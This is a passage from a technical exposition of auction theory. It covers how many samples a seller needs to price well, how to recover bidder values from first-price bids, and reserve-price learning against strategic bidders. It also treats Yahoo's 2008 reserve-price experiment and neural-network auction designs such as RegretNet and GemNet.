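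With two samples, the price that would earn the most on the samples is the higher one if it is at least twice the lower one, and the lower one otherwise. Babaioff and colleagues prove that charging this price guarantees at least 50.9 percent of the optimal revenue for regular distributions. But a second sample can reduce revenue for some distributions. In their example, a price p between 1 and 10 sells with probability 1/p, and the top tenth of values are packed into a narrow range just above 10. Any price from 1 to 10 earns 1. A price equal to one of the values just above 10 earns only 0.5 on average, because half the buyers in that range have slightly lower values. A seller who has one sample and charges its value sets a price in this range a tenth of the time and earns 0.95 on average. With two samples, the seller charges a price in this range whenever one sample falls there and the other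 is below 5, which happens 16 percent of the time, and average revenue drops to 0.917.

### One buyer and a target of 1 − ε

Huang and colleagues show that a seller facing one buyer needs about 1/ε³ samples to get within a fraction ε of the optimal revenue when the value distribution is regular, 1/ε^1.5 when it has a monotone hazard rate and H/ε² when values lie between 1 and H. Ignoring constants, reaching 99 percent of the optimum takes about a million samples for regular distributions and a thousand for those with a monotone hazard rate. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* closes the logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds in these two cases.

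The regular case needs many samples because the best price may sell very rarely. The seller can ignore prices that sell with probability below ε, because if the revenue curve peaks at one of them, concavity guarantees revenue of at least (1 − ε)R* at q = ε. But the seller may have to consider prices that sell with probability as low as ε. About mε of the m samples are at or above such a price, and this count varies randomly by about √(mε). To keep the relative error below ε, m has to be at least 1/ε³. The same reasoning explains the factor H for values between 1 and H, where a price of H that sells with probability 1/H earns as much as a price of 1 that always sells.

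If the value distribution has a monotone hazard rate, the best price sells with a probability q* of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent. Under the same condition, Huang and colleagues prove that a price selling with probability q earns at least ¼(q − q*)²R* less than the best price, where R* is the best price's revenue. Any price that loses only a fraction ε of R* must therefore sell with a probability within 2√ε of q*.

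Errors in the estimated revenue of nearby prices also tend to go in the same direction. If the samples include too few high values, all the prices near the peak look worse, and their ranking hardly changes. Only samples that fall between two prices can change their ranking. For prices whose sale probabilities differ by √ε, about m√ε of the m samples fall between them, with random variation of about √(m√ε). Dividing this variation by m and requiring the result to be less than ε gives m > 1/ε^1.5. This is fewer than the 1/ε² samples needed to estimate the revenue of one fixed price to within ε, so the seller can find a nearly optimal price without knowing accurately how much it earns.

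### Several bidders

The table gives the number of samples needed from each bidder, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In the last row, the seller's revenue must be within ε of the optimum in absolute terms.

| Value distributions | One buyer | n bidders, Cole and Roughgarden | n bidders, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1/ε³ | between n/ε and n¹⁰/ε⁷ | n/ε³ |
| Monotone hazard rate | 1/ε^1.5 | between n/√ε and n¹⁰/ε⁷ | n/ε² |
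| Between 1 and H | H/ε² | not covered | nH/ε² |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1/ε² | not covered | n/ε² |

Cole and Roughgarden proved that the number of samples per bidder must grow with the number of bidders, but left a wide gap between their upper and lower bounds. For ten bidders (n = 10) with regular distributions and a target of 90 percent of the optimal revenue (ε = 0.1), their upper bound is about 10¹⁷ samples per bidder. Guo and colleagues reduce this to about 10,000 and prove that no method can improve on their bounds by more than logarithmic factors for any class of distributions they consider. Assuming a monotone hazard rate lowers the requirement to n/ε², which is a smaller improvement than with one buyer, where the requirement falls to 1/ε^1.5.

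These are guarantees for the worst distribution in each family, so a particular market may need less data. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) studies how fast the seller's error shrinks for one fixed distribution as samples accumulate.

The number of bidders, n, matters because when there are many, each wins only occasionally, often with an unusually high value. Guo and colleagues construct a case in which bidder 1 has a known value and wins by default. Every other bidder has one of two similar distributions, which differ only for values that occur about once in n draws. A bidder with a value in that range should beat bidder 1 under one distribution but not the other. Only about one sample in n helps the seller tell which distribution a bidder has, and when values are between 0 and 1, the seller needs about 1/ε² such samples to be sure.

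Cole and Roughgarden's lower bound uses bids higher than anything in the data. Suppose each bidder's value is at least p with probability 1/(p + 1) for every p up to that bidder's cap, and never exceeds the cap. Every virtual value below the cap is −1, and the virtual value at the cap is the cap itself. Now suppose two bidders report values near 50, higher than any of their past values. If one is at their cap and the other has a higher cap, their virtual values are about 50 and −1, but the seller can't tell from the data which is which. Cole and Roughgarden prove that in such cases any auction fails to sell to the right bidder at least a third of the time.

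### Why different bidders need separate data

If all bidders have the same regular distribution, the seller can pool their past values, and the number of samples needed depends only on ε. Pooling does not work when bidders have different distributions. In the earlier example, where two bidders' values are uniform on [0,1] and [0,2], an auction based on the pooled values sets a reserve price of 2/3 for both bidders and treats all values between about 0.88 and 1.21 alike. It earns 0.556, while the optimal auction earns 0.646. More data does not reduce this 14 percent loss, because it only improves the estimate of the pooled distribution, which differs from each bidder's own.

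Separate data on each bidder let the seller set different reserve prices and handicap the stronger bidder. How detailed the data must be depends on how close the seller wants to get to the optimal revenue. According to Cole and Roughgarden, one sample per bidder is enough to guarantee a quarter of that revenue, even when the bidders have different regular distributions.

### Targeted sampling

If only the highest values matter, a seller could collect only those to save effort. *Targeting Makes Sample Efficiency in Auction Design* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a seller who can ask for a random past value from a chosen part of a bidder's distribution, such as the top 40 percent. A parameter Δ sets the narrowest part the seller may request. Hu and colleagues include this limit because privacy rules and data providers might not allow arbitrarily precise requests.

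For values between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed per bidder falls from about n/ε² to about nΔ/ε², though never below about 1/ε. With 100 bidders and ε = 0.01, it falls from a million to 10,000 if the seller can request the top 1 percent (Δ = 0.01).

The saving is possible because each bidder has some top share of values that accounts for almost all of that bidder's contribution to the optimal revenue, and these shares add up to roughly 1 across all bidders, apart from logarithmic factors. One bidder's share may be close to 1 if the others are unlikely to win, or all the shares may be near 1/n if the n bidders are similar. Because the seller does not know the shares in advance, Hu and colleagues have the seller sample from each bidder's whole distribution, then from the top half, the top quarter and so on, and combine the results into one discounted distribution. They acknowledge that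 few data markets support such requests today.

### Learning from accepted and refused prices

Some sellers never observe buyers' values. A shopkeeper knows which customers bought at the posted price, but not how much more they would have paid. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026) studies how many of these yes-or-no observations a seller needs to earn a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue from one buyer.

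*Query-Sample Tradeoffs* proves that no fixed number of answers to price offers is enough on its own, even if the values are uniform on an interval between 0 and 1. A seller who hears only refusals learns that the prices were too high, but not whether the right price is a tenth or a millionth of the lowest one tried. One true past value solves this by revealing the rough scale of the values. After that, the seller needs about 1/ε² answers if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate and 1/ε³ if it is regular. In the regular case, this matches the number of full values needed up to a constant factor, although each answer reveals much less.

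The seller can make up for the missing information by choosing which prices to test. For a regular distribution, the method first estimates the optimal revenue to within 10 percent and then lists about 1/ε candidate prices. After dropping the clearly bad ones, it tests the two prices that divide the remaining list into thirds and discards the outer third next to the price that earns less. It repeats this until it finds a good price. The search works because the revenue curve is concave, so revenue doesn't rise again after passing its peak. *Bandit Sequential Posted Pricing via Half-Concavity* (2023) relies on a similar property. For regular distributions on [0,1], revenue as a function of price is concave up to the best price, though not always beyond it.

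*Query-Sample Tradeoffs* finds that samples, which give full values, and yes-or-no answers hardly substitute for each other when the distribution is regular or has a monotone hazard rate. A seller with a small fixed fraction of the necessary samples still needs about as many answers as a seller with only one sample. Samples can be traded for answers more gradually if the seller assumes only that the average hazard rate up to each price never falls as the price rises. For a target of 99 percent, and again leaving constants aside, the seller then needs 10,000 samples and no answers, 1,000 samples and 100,000 answers, or 100 samples and a million answers.

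With several items, the number of samples needed depends on whether a bidder's values for different items are independent. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Gonczarowski and Weinberg that the number grows only polynomially when the values are independent, even though nobody has a general formula for the optimal auction. Dughmi and colleagues proved that it can grow exponentially when the values can be correlated in any way. *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (2025) considers a buyer who wants only one of several items and has independent values for them. It gives nearly exact figures for how many samples, or how many yes-or-no answers, are needed to learn the best item prices.

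## Inferring values from bids, and doing without a distribution

Sellers usually have records of bids, which need not equal values. For example, *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an advertising platform knows the value distributions from historical data. The recorded bids are the values if honest bidding was best in the past auctions, but if bidders had a reason to bid less than their values, as in a first-price auction, the seller must first infer the value behind each bid.

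Suppose two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] have been competing in first-price auctions, each bidding half their value. Their bids are uniform on [0,0.5]. A seller who mistakes them for values calculates a virtual value of 2b − 0.5 for a bid of b and sets a reserve price of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the seller then switches to a second-price auction with this reserve, the bidders bid their true values and expected revenue is

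1/3 + 0.25² − (4/3) × 0.25³ = 0.375.

The seller would earn 0.417 with the correct reserve and 0.333 with none, so the mistake costs the seller half of what a reserve can add. The mistake matters less with more bidders. If there were ten, each would bid 90 percent of their value, so the same mistake would give a reserve of 0.45.

### From bids back to values

*Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that a seller can recover the value distribution from the bids and the number of bidders, without assuming that the distribution belongs to a particular family, such as the normal distributions.

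Let G be the distribution of bids and g its density, and suppose n bidders with independent values from one distribution all bid in the same way. A bid of b beats the n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so a bidder with value v expects to gain (v − b)G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. A slightly higher bid wins more often but pays more for each win. At the best bid, the two effects cancel:

(v − b)(n − 1)g(b)G(b)ⁿ⁻² = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

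Solving for v gives

v = b + G(b)/((n − 1)g(b)).

The right-hand side contains only the bid, the number of bidders and the distribution of bids, all of which the seller can observe or estimate. In the example, G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so v = 2b, and the seller recovers the true values by doubling the bids.

*Mechanism Redesign* (2017) applies the same reasoning to all-pay auctions. With two bidders, a bidder with value v who bids b gains vG(b) − b on average, and maximizing this over b gives v = 1/g(b). If values are uniform on [0,1], a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.32. The density of bids at 0.32 is 1.25, so the formula gives 1/1.25 = 0.8, the bidder's value.

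Both formulas divide by a density, so noise in the density estimate distorts inferred values as well as estimated virtual values. Of 100 bids from the first-price example, about ten should fall between 0.275 and 0.325. If only seven did, the value inferred from a bid of 0.3 would be 0.73 instead of 0.6, and if thirteen did, it would be 0.53.

### If bidders don't bid as the formula assumes

The formula assumes that bidders are risk neutral, do not collude and are in equilibrium, so that each bid is the best response to how the others actually bid. Suppose two inexperienced bidders with values uniform on [0,1] bid their full value in a first-price auction. The formula still doubles their bids to estimate their values, so the seller concludes that values are uniform on [0,2], sets a reserve of 1 and sells nothing because no bidder's value exceeds 1.

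Risk aversion causes a smaller error of the same kind. The risk-averse bidders in the earlier example, whose satisfaction from a gain of g is √g, each bid two-thirds of their value. Doubling these bids overestimates every value by a third. The reserve rises to 0.667, and a second-price auction with that reserve earns 0.383.

Some patterns of bids can't come from equilibrium. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalizes a result of Guerre and colleagues that bids are consistent with a monotone equilibrium exactly when they are independent, share one distribution and give inferred values that rise with the bid. Suppose that in a two-bidder auction 20 percent of bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the other 80 percent between 0.4 and 0.5. The inferred value is 0.8 for a bid just below 0.4 and 0.425 for a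 bid just above it. But a bidder with a value of 0.8 should not bid just below 0.4, because a slightly higher bid would beat many more rival bids.

Hsu and colleagues developed a statistical test for such reversals and applied it to asphalt paving contracts, where the lowest bid wins. The test found evidence of a reversal in the data where an earlier study had detected collusion, and no reversal where that study had found none. A reversal alone does not prove collusion, since bidding mistakes or values that are not independent could also produce one. Passing the test also does not prove that the inferred values are right. The inexperienced and the risk-averse bidders would both pass, because doubling their bids gives values that rise with the bid.

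A seller who doubts the equilibrium assumption can replace it, but still needs some assumption about how bidders behave. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) uses a different notion of equilibrium, for bidders who are unsure how their rivals will bid. Under some conditions, it also recovers a unique value distribution from the bids, without using a bid density.

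### Bidders who know that the seller is learning

A second-price auction held only once doesn't require inferring values from bids. But if the bids determine the reserve in later auctions, bidders have a reason to bid low.

When today's bid sets tomorrow's price, a buyer can gain by bidding dishonestly, even if each day's rule is truthful on its own. Suppose the only buyer has value 0.8 on both days. Today the seller charges 0.5 if the buyer bids at least that much, and tomorrow the price will equal today's bid. An honest bid gains the buyer 0.3 today and nothing tomorrow. A bid of 0.5 gains 0.3 on both days. A bid of zero loses today's sale but gains 0.8 tomorrow, which is the highest possible total.

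Competition makes low bids costly, but only slightly for small reductions. Against one rival with a uniform value, a bidder who bids s below their value loses a profitable purchase only if the rival's bid falls between that bid and their value. This happens with probability s and costs s/2 on average, so the expected cost is s²/2. The benefit of a lower future reserve is proportional to s, so a small enough reduction always leaves the bidder better off.

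The most profitable reduction in a bid depends on how much the bid affects the reserve and how often the bidder will return. Suppose the seller sets the reserve to the average of 1,000 bids, which is right for uniform values if the bids are honest. Lowering one bid by s lowers the reserve by s/1,000. A bidder with value 0.8 who faces one rival in a later auction pays the reserve about half the time, and so saves s/2,000 on average. For a single later auction, the best reduction is only 0.0005. If the bidder expects to take part in 1,000 later auctions with that reserve, the total saving is s/2, so the best reduction is 0.5 and the bidder bids 0.3.

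*Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020) contrasts this problem with earlier research on pricing, in which each buyer was too small to affect future prices. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, point out that choosing the price that would have earned the most on past bids generally gives no useful guarantee against bidders who plan ahead. They obtain revenue close to the optimum if either no single bidder takes part in a constant fraction of the auctions or bidders care somewhat less about later gains than about immediate ones. In the example with 1,000 later auctions, a bidder who discounts gains by 1 percent per auction would lower their bid by about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

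Their algorithms also use techniques from differential privacy to control what each bidder learns about the others' bids. These techniques add random noise to a calculation so that one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. This property, usually used to protect secrets, also limits what a bidder can gain by misreporting, because a false bid barely changes future prices.

Another remedy is to set each bidder's reserve using only the other bidders' past bids. Bidders then can't lower their own reserve by bidding low. But they can still affect their rivals' reserves, and might bid too high to price those rivals out of later auctions. The method also needs other bidders whose values come from a similar distribution.

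If a single buyer returns with the same value every time and is perfectly patient, the seller can't profit from learning that value. Over many rounds, the buyer's average gain is the value times the share of rounds in which the buyer gets the item, minus the average payment. This has the same form as the gain in a one-item auction, with that share replacing the probability of winning. Myerson's theorem therefore applies, and for a value uniform between 0 and 1, no scheme can average more than 0.25 per round, which the seller could earn by always charging 0.5.

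### Estimated reserve prices at Yahoo

In 2008, Yahoo tested reserve prices based on Myerson's theory in its search advertising auctions. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) wrote in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* that they knew of no earlier direct application of the theory.

Advertisers bid for a keyword, such as "Hawaii". Higher bids get higher positions on the page, and each advertiser pays the next bid down for each click. This is a second-price auction when there is one position, but with several positions, bidding one's true value is no longer always best. Suppose the top position gets one click and the second gets 0.7, and an advertiser who values a click at 1 faces a single rival bid of 0.9. Winning the top position gains 0.1, while the second position gains 0.7 because there is no lower bid to pay.

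Virtual values apply here with expected clicks in place of the probability of winning, and the best reserve is again the value at which the virtual value is zero. The reserve matters more than with one item because the lower positions are nearly free without it. Suppose two advertisers with values uniform on [0,1] compete for two positions, and the second position gets 0.7 times as many clicks as the first. The higher advertiser's virtual value averages 1/3 and the lower's averages −1/3, so revenue without a reserve is 1/3 − 0.7/3 = 0.1. A reserve of 0.5 raises it to 0.475. With six advertisers and six positions, and the same ratio of clicks between successive positions, the reserve still adds 45 percent to revenue, compared with 0.3 percent when there is only one item.

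Yahoo selected 461,648 keywords and estimated a value distribution for each from several weeks of bids. The company assumed that values followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and simulated equilibrium bids for many combinations of mean, spread and number of bidders. It then chose the combination that best reproduced the observed number of bidders and the average and spread of the bids. It left out the highest bid in each auction because any sufficiently high top bid leads to the same outcome. It also had to estimate the number of bidders because the existing reserve of 10 cents kept anyone with a lower value out of the data.

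The median estimate of the best reserve was 20 cents, and a tenth of the estimates were above 72 cents. For most keywords, Yahoo moved the reserve only 40 to 60 percent of the way from 10 cents to the estimate. Simulations suggested that this caution would lose little revenue. For a keyword with six bidders and a best reserve of 37 cents, a reserve of 10 cents earned 86 percent of the maximum and a reserve of 23.5 cents earned 96 percent.

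The new reserves applied to 438,632 keywords chosen at random, and the other 23,016 kept the old one. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared how revenue changed in the two groups from a 30-day period in May and June to a 30-day period in August. In a simple comparison, the estimated gain from the new reserves was 13 percent, but this was only marginally significant, and dropping a single keyword from the control group cut the estimate to about 8 percent. Search volumes had changed a great deal for some keywords, such as those related to the Beijing Olympics. When Ostrovsky and Schwarz held search volumes fixed, the estimated gain was 2.7 percent and highly significant. These estimates are from the 2009 working paper and differ from those in the version published in 2023.

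| Keywords | Estimated effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| All | +2.7% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| Estimated best reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Estimated best reserve below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | about +2.5% |

The theory predicts the larger gain with few advertisers. The losses occurred where the estimates or the model were too rough. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that advertisers may bid carelessly on rarely searched keywords, which also provide less data. For keywords with low estimated reserves, they point to Yahoo's adjustment for ad quality, which lowered reserves for popular ads. Some advertisers could therefore face a reserve below the old 10 cents.

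The experiment tested several changes together, and no group of keywords received a higher reserve that was the same for every keyword. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of estimating distributions from the benefit of simply raising reserves. Yahoo also ignored the feedback problem. Ostrovsky and Schwarz note that it could have based each advertiser's reserve on the other advertisers' bids, but Yahoo wanted one reserve per keyword, apart from the quality adjustment, and any one advertiser has little effect when there are many. The 30-day test also left advertisers little time to learn to bid lower.

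A later field experiment, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, found that reserves raised a publisher's revenue by 35 percent compared with no reserve. Yahoo's figure is not directly comparable, because Yahoo's baseline was a reserve it had already raised from 1 cent to 10 cents by trial and error.

### Predictions that are sometimes unrelated to the value

A seller may also use machine learning to predict each buyer's value. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) studies predictions that are sometimes hallucinations, meaning that they are plausible but unrelated to the buyer. In the simplest version of the model, a prediction is wrong with a known probability γ. A correct prediction equals the buyer's value exactly, and a wrong one is a random draw from the distribution of values.

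Suppose values are uniform on [0,1], one prediction in five is wrong, and the prediction for this buyer is 0.6. The seller believes the value is exactly 0.6 with probability 0.8 and otherwise uniform. Lowering the price from just above 0.6 to 0.6 makes a sale much more likely while barely reducing the price, so the virtual value at 0.6 is 0.6. Just above 0.6, the virtual value is 2v − 1, or about 0.2. The virtual value therefore falls as the value rises past 0.6, even though the uniform distribution is regular. Ironing replaces the virtual values from 0.6 to about 0.795 with a constant 0.59. Below 0.6, the virtual value is 2v − 5, which is negative because a lower price reduces revenue in the likely case that the value is 0.6.

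The ordinary formula is undefined at the prediction, where the distribution has no density, and ignoring the predicted value can lose the seller a lot of revenue. If the prediction is 0.45 and one prediction in ten is wrong, the virtual values on either side give a price of 0.5. The seller would make a sale at that price only if the prediction was wrong and the value was above 0.5, so expected revenue would be 0.025, compared with 0.43 at a price of 0.45.

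With a single buyer, the best price depends on the prediction in a surprisingly simple way. If values are uniform and four predictions in five are wrong, the seller should:

- ignore predictions below 0.25 and charge 0.5, the best price without a prediction
- charge the predicted value if it is between 0.25 and 0.625
- charge 0.625 if the prediction is higher.

The cap protects the seller from losing most buyers when a prediction is high but false. Even with predictions this unreliable, expected revenue is 0.270, compared with 0.25 without predictions. It rises to 0.342 if half the predictions are wrong and 0.435 if one in five is wrong.

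For some distributions, the seller should follow the highest predictions again. Suppose the density of values is 2(1 − v), which makes high values rare, and 77 percent of predictions are wrong. The seller caps the price at 0.56 for predictions between 0.56 and 0.88 but charges the predicted value for higher ones. A prediction of 0.95 is correct only 23 percent of the time, but the extra revenue when it is correct exceeds the revenue from sales lost when it is wrong.

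Charging the predicted value works badly if correct predictions contain even a tiny error, because half of them will be slightly too high and the buyer will refuse. Lobel and colleagues therefore subtract a small buffer from the price whenever the seller follows the prediction. For values between 0 and 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, their formula gives a buffer of 0.03. They also consider a seller who doesn't know how often predictions are wrong and wants to limit the largest possible loss compared with a seller who does. For uniform values, this seller charges 0.5 if the prediction is below 0.134, the predicted value if it is between 0.134 and 0.5, and √(s − 1/4) for a higher prediction s, so a prediction of 0.9 leads to a price of 0.81.

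With several bidders, different predictions make the bidders unequal even if their values come from one distribution. A simpler alternative to the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a personal reserve for each bidder. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) distinguishes two versions. Suppose bidder 1 bids 0.9 and has a reserve of 1, while bidder 2 bids 0.7 and has a reserve of 0.5. A "lazy" auction picks bidder 1 as the winner but sells nothing, because the bid is below the reserve. An "eager" auction first removes bidder 1 and then sells to bidder 2 for 0.5.

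Lazy reserves are easy to optimize and test because each bidder's reserve affects only the revenue from that bidder. With eager reserves, removing one bidder may result in a sale to another, so the effect of one reserve depends on the others. Finding the best eager reserves is computationally hard, and simple experiments on them lead to wrong conclusions.

Lobel and colleagues use eager reserves because these earn at least as much as lazy reserves set at the same prices. Setting each bidder's reserve at the best price for selling to that bidder alone can earn less than using the predictions as reserves. They therefore remove the cap for the bidders with the highest predictions. In their numerical experiments, this typically earned at least 97 percent of the optimal revenue, provided the seller chose the number of uncapped bidders well.

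The optimum in this comparison assumes that bidders know the predictions. If the seller could keep the predictions secret, it could use them as Crémer and McLean's auction uses rivals' correlated reports. It could take the whole surplus through bets on the predictions, but bidders would have to trust numbers that they could not check.

### The case against relying on a distribution

The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory was weakest where it assumed that people share knowledge of each other's beliefs, and that useful theory would have to assume less and less of this. Myerson's auction partly meets this criticism because honest bidding is a dominant strategy, so bidders don't need to know the value distributions. The seller still needs to know them.

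Bulow and Klemperer proved that if bidders' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with no reserve and one extra bidder earns at least as much expected revenue as the optimal auction. A seller who can attract another bidder therefore doesn't need to know the distribution to match that revenue. For values uniform on [0,1], the optimal auction earns 1/4 on average with one bidder, and a second-price auction with two earns 1/3. The optimal auction with two bidders earns 5/12, and a second-price auction with three earns 1/2.

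To see why, take n + 1 bidders and suppose that the seller must sell. The best auction then sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, even if it is negative. With a common regular distribution, this is the bidder with the highest value, so a second-price auction without a reserve is optimal. Another auction that always sells runs Myerson's auction with the first n bidders and, if none of them wins, gives the item to the last bidder for free. This earns the optimal revenue for n bidders, so the second-price auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least as much.

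The extra bidder has to resemble the others. If a seller has one bidder with a value uniform on [0,1] and attracts a second with a value uniform on [0,0.1], a second-price auction earns less than 0.05 on average. Offering the first bidder a price of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average. The bidders' values must also be private and independent, and none may be lower than the seller's own value for the item.

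Regularity matters too. Suppose each bidder's value is 100 with probability 1/100 and zero otherwise. A seller who knows this charges a single bidder 100 and earns 1 on average. A second-price auction earns money only if at least two bidders have a value of 100, so it earns 0.01 on average with two bidders and needs sixteen to average more than 1.

Cai and Saxena prove a similar result for several items. If bidders' values for each item come from a common regular distribution, simple auctions that do not use the distribution can earn 99 percent of what the optimal auction earns from n bidders. The simple auctions need more bidders to do this, but a constant multiple of n is enough, however many items there are. If the items were sold separately, the multiple would have to grow with the number of items.

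The extra bidders may not exist. Half of the keywords in Yahoo's experiment had fewer than about 5.5 advertisers on average, and a search engine can't create another company that wants to advertise hotels in Hawaii. The theorem compares the value of competition with the value of auction design, but a seller generally doesn't have to choose between them, because one who finds another bidder can also set a reserve and earn still more. The seller does have to choose if taking part is costly and a high reserve would keep bidders away.

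A seller with no past data and no extra bidders can still use some bidders' reports to set prices for others. With one item, this usually sacrifices useful competition. For example, if the seller excludes one of three bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1] and uses that bidder's report as a reserve for the other two, revenue averages 1/3, compared with 1/2 when all three compete.

The method is more useful when the seller can make a copy for everyone, as with software. Bidders then don't compete, so a second-price auction earns nothing, no matter how many join. The seller can instead divide them at random into two groups, find the price that would have earned the most in each group, and charge that price to the other group. Bidders can't affect their own price, so they have no reason to misstate their values. If all values fall within a known range, average revenue per bidder approaches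 that of the best single price as the number of bidders grows.

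## Learned auctions tested where the optimum is known

A seller who can sample values from the bidders' distributions can also search for a good auction by computer. Dütting and colleagues did this with neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The networks take the bids as input and output who gets each item and what each bidder pays. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to raise average revenue on sampled values. Unlike most machine learning, it uses no examples of right answers, only a score for each auction tried.

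Training has to reward revenue and also penalize rules that give bidders a reason to lie. The network receives the sampled values as honest bids whatever the rules are, so if it were trained only for revenue, it would learn to charge all bidders their full bids.

### Ex-post regret

A bidder's ex-post regret is the most they could have gained by misreporting, once all bids are known. Let uᵢ(r) be what bidder i gains by reporting r when the others report their true values. Expected regret is then

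E[ max over r of uᵢ(r) − uᵢ(vᵢ) ],

averaged over all the bidders' values. Regret is never negative, because reporting r = vᵢ is one of the options. An auction is DSIC if every bidder's expected regret is zero, leaving aside combinations of values that have probability zero.

Suppose there is one item and one buyer with a value uniform on [0,1]. The auction sells if the bid b is at least 0.5, at a price of

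0.5 + 0.04(b − 0.5).

An honest buyer with value 0.9 pays 0.516 but could have paid 0.5 by bidding 0.5, so their regret is 0.016. Averaged over all values, regret is 0.005. If the buyer is honest, the auction earns 0.255, more than the 0.25 maximum for any truthful auction. But a buyer who understands the rule will bid 0.5, which reduces revenue to 0.25.

### RegretNet's training loop

RegretNet, the general-purpose design of Dütting and colleagues, consists of two networks. For each item, the allocation network gives a score to every bidder and one to keeping the item, and it converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of what they expect to receive. Truthful bidders therefore never pay more than their allocation is worth to them, so RegretNet always satisfies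 IR. Nothing in its structure makes honesty the best policy, so training has to achieve that:

1. Take a batch of 128 sets of sampled values.
2. For each bidder in each set, search for the best misreport. The search starts from a guess, calculates how a small change in the report would affect the bidder's gain, and moves the report in the direction that raises it. After 25 such steps, it saves the result as the starting point for the next time these values come up.
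3. Subtract the gain from honesty from the gain from the misreport. The difference is the estimated regret.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, which is −revenue + Σλᵢ·regretᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ regretᵢ)².
5. After every 100 batches, raise each λᵢ by ρ times bidder i's regret.

The multiplier λᵢ sets how heavily the loss penalizes regret, and it rises until the regret is gone. If training is restricted to auctions that charge one uniform buyer 0.5 + c(b − 0.5), with c between 0 and 1, the expected regret and the revenue above 0.25 both equal R = c/8. With ρ = 1, the loss is −0.25 − R + λR + R²/2, which is lowest at R = 1 − λ, or at the largest possible R, 0.125, if that is smaller. While λ is below 0.875, training therefore sets c = 1, and the buyer pays the full bid. When λ reaches 0.995, R is 0.005, which gives the auction in the example. The next update raises λ to 1, and the regret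 disappears.

Dütting and colleagues saw the same order in real training runs, which mostly raised revenue at first and reduced regret later. Unlike in the example, some regret usually remains. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains that the starting values of λ and ρ and the growth rate of ρ control the trade-off between revenue and regret.

Dütting and colleagues tested trained networks on 10,000 new sets of values. For each bidder, they searched for the most profitable misreport from 1,000 random starting points, took 2,000 steps from each, and kept the largest regret. In one well-trained auction, ten random misreports all moved to the buyer's true values within 50 steps. But *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) stresses that regret in RegretNet can only be measured, not ruled out, and that a search can miss the most profitable misreport.

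A simpler version replaces the search with 100 random misreports for each set of values. It trained about four times as fast and did about as well on small problems. With many items, 100 random misreports cover too little of the space of possible misreports, and regret was higher.

### Designs that are truthful whatever the weights

Another approach is to build the network so that every setting of its weights gives a truthful auction. Training can then maximize revenue without measuring regret.

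MyersonNet does this for a single item. It scores each bid with a learned function, one per bidder, that always rises with the bid. The item goes to the bidder with the highest score if that score is positive, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. This is truthful for any rising functions, by the threshold argument, and the virtual values earn the most when the distributions are regular. MyersonNet builds each function from 50 straight lines with positive slopes, in five groups of ten. It takes the highest line in each group and then the lowest of the five results, which rises because all the lines do.

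The winner changes abruptly when one bidder's score overtakes another's, so the exact rule provides no useful gradient for training. MyersonNet therefore trains with a softened rule that splits the item between bidders whose scores are nearly equal, then uses the exact rule after training.

RochetNet handles one buyer and any number of items. It learns a menu of options, each with a price and a probability of receiving each item. The buyer gets the option that is best according to their report, so lying can't get them a better one. The menu always includes receiving nothing and paying nothing, so RochetNet also satisfies IR. Dütting and colleagues gave it 1,000 options, far more than the optimal menus they tested needed, and training took less than ten minutes.

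*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) gives each of several bidders a menu that depends on the other bidders' reports but never on the bidder's own. Every DSIC auction has this form. However, two bidders may choose the same item. Suppose two bidders report 0.58 and 0.60 for a single item, and the network offers it to the first for 0.57 and to the second for 0.58. Both want to buy. Giving each a half chance would avoid selling the item twice, but a bidder's report could then affect their own allocation by changing the rival's choice, and truthful reporting might no longer be best.

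GemNet penalizes such conflicts during training and removes any that remain afterwards by changing prices. In the example, it could raise the first bidder's price to 0.60 whenever the rival reports 0.60. At each point on a grid of possible reports, it finds the smallest price changes that make every bidder prefer an option compatible with the others' choices, with a safety margin. Wang and colleagues limit how fast the network's outputs can change, so they can prove that a large enough margin also prevents conflicts between grid points. A solution always exists because prices can rise until a bidder prefers to buy nothing.

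For two bidders and two items, a grid of 100 by 100 values per bidder gave 10,000 of these price problems. GemNet's menus already worked at about two-thirds of the points, and shortcuts reduced the average time for each of the others from 2.7 hours to about a second. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

### What a known optimum can test

Myerson's construction already gives the optimal auction for a single item, so training a network to find it is useful only as a test. An and Du call recovering known solutions a key validation of learned auctions.

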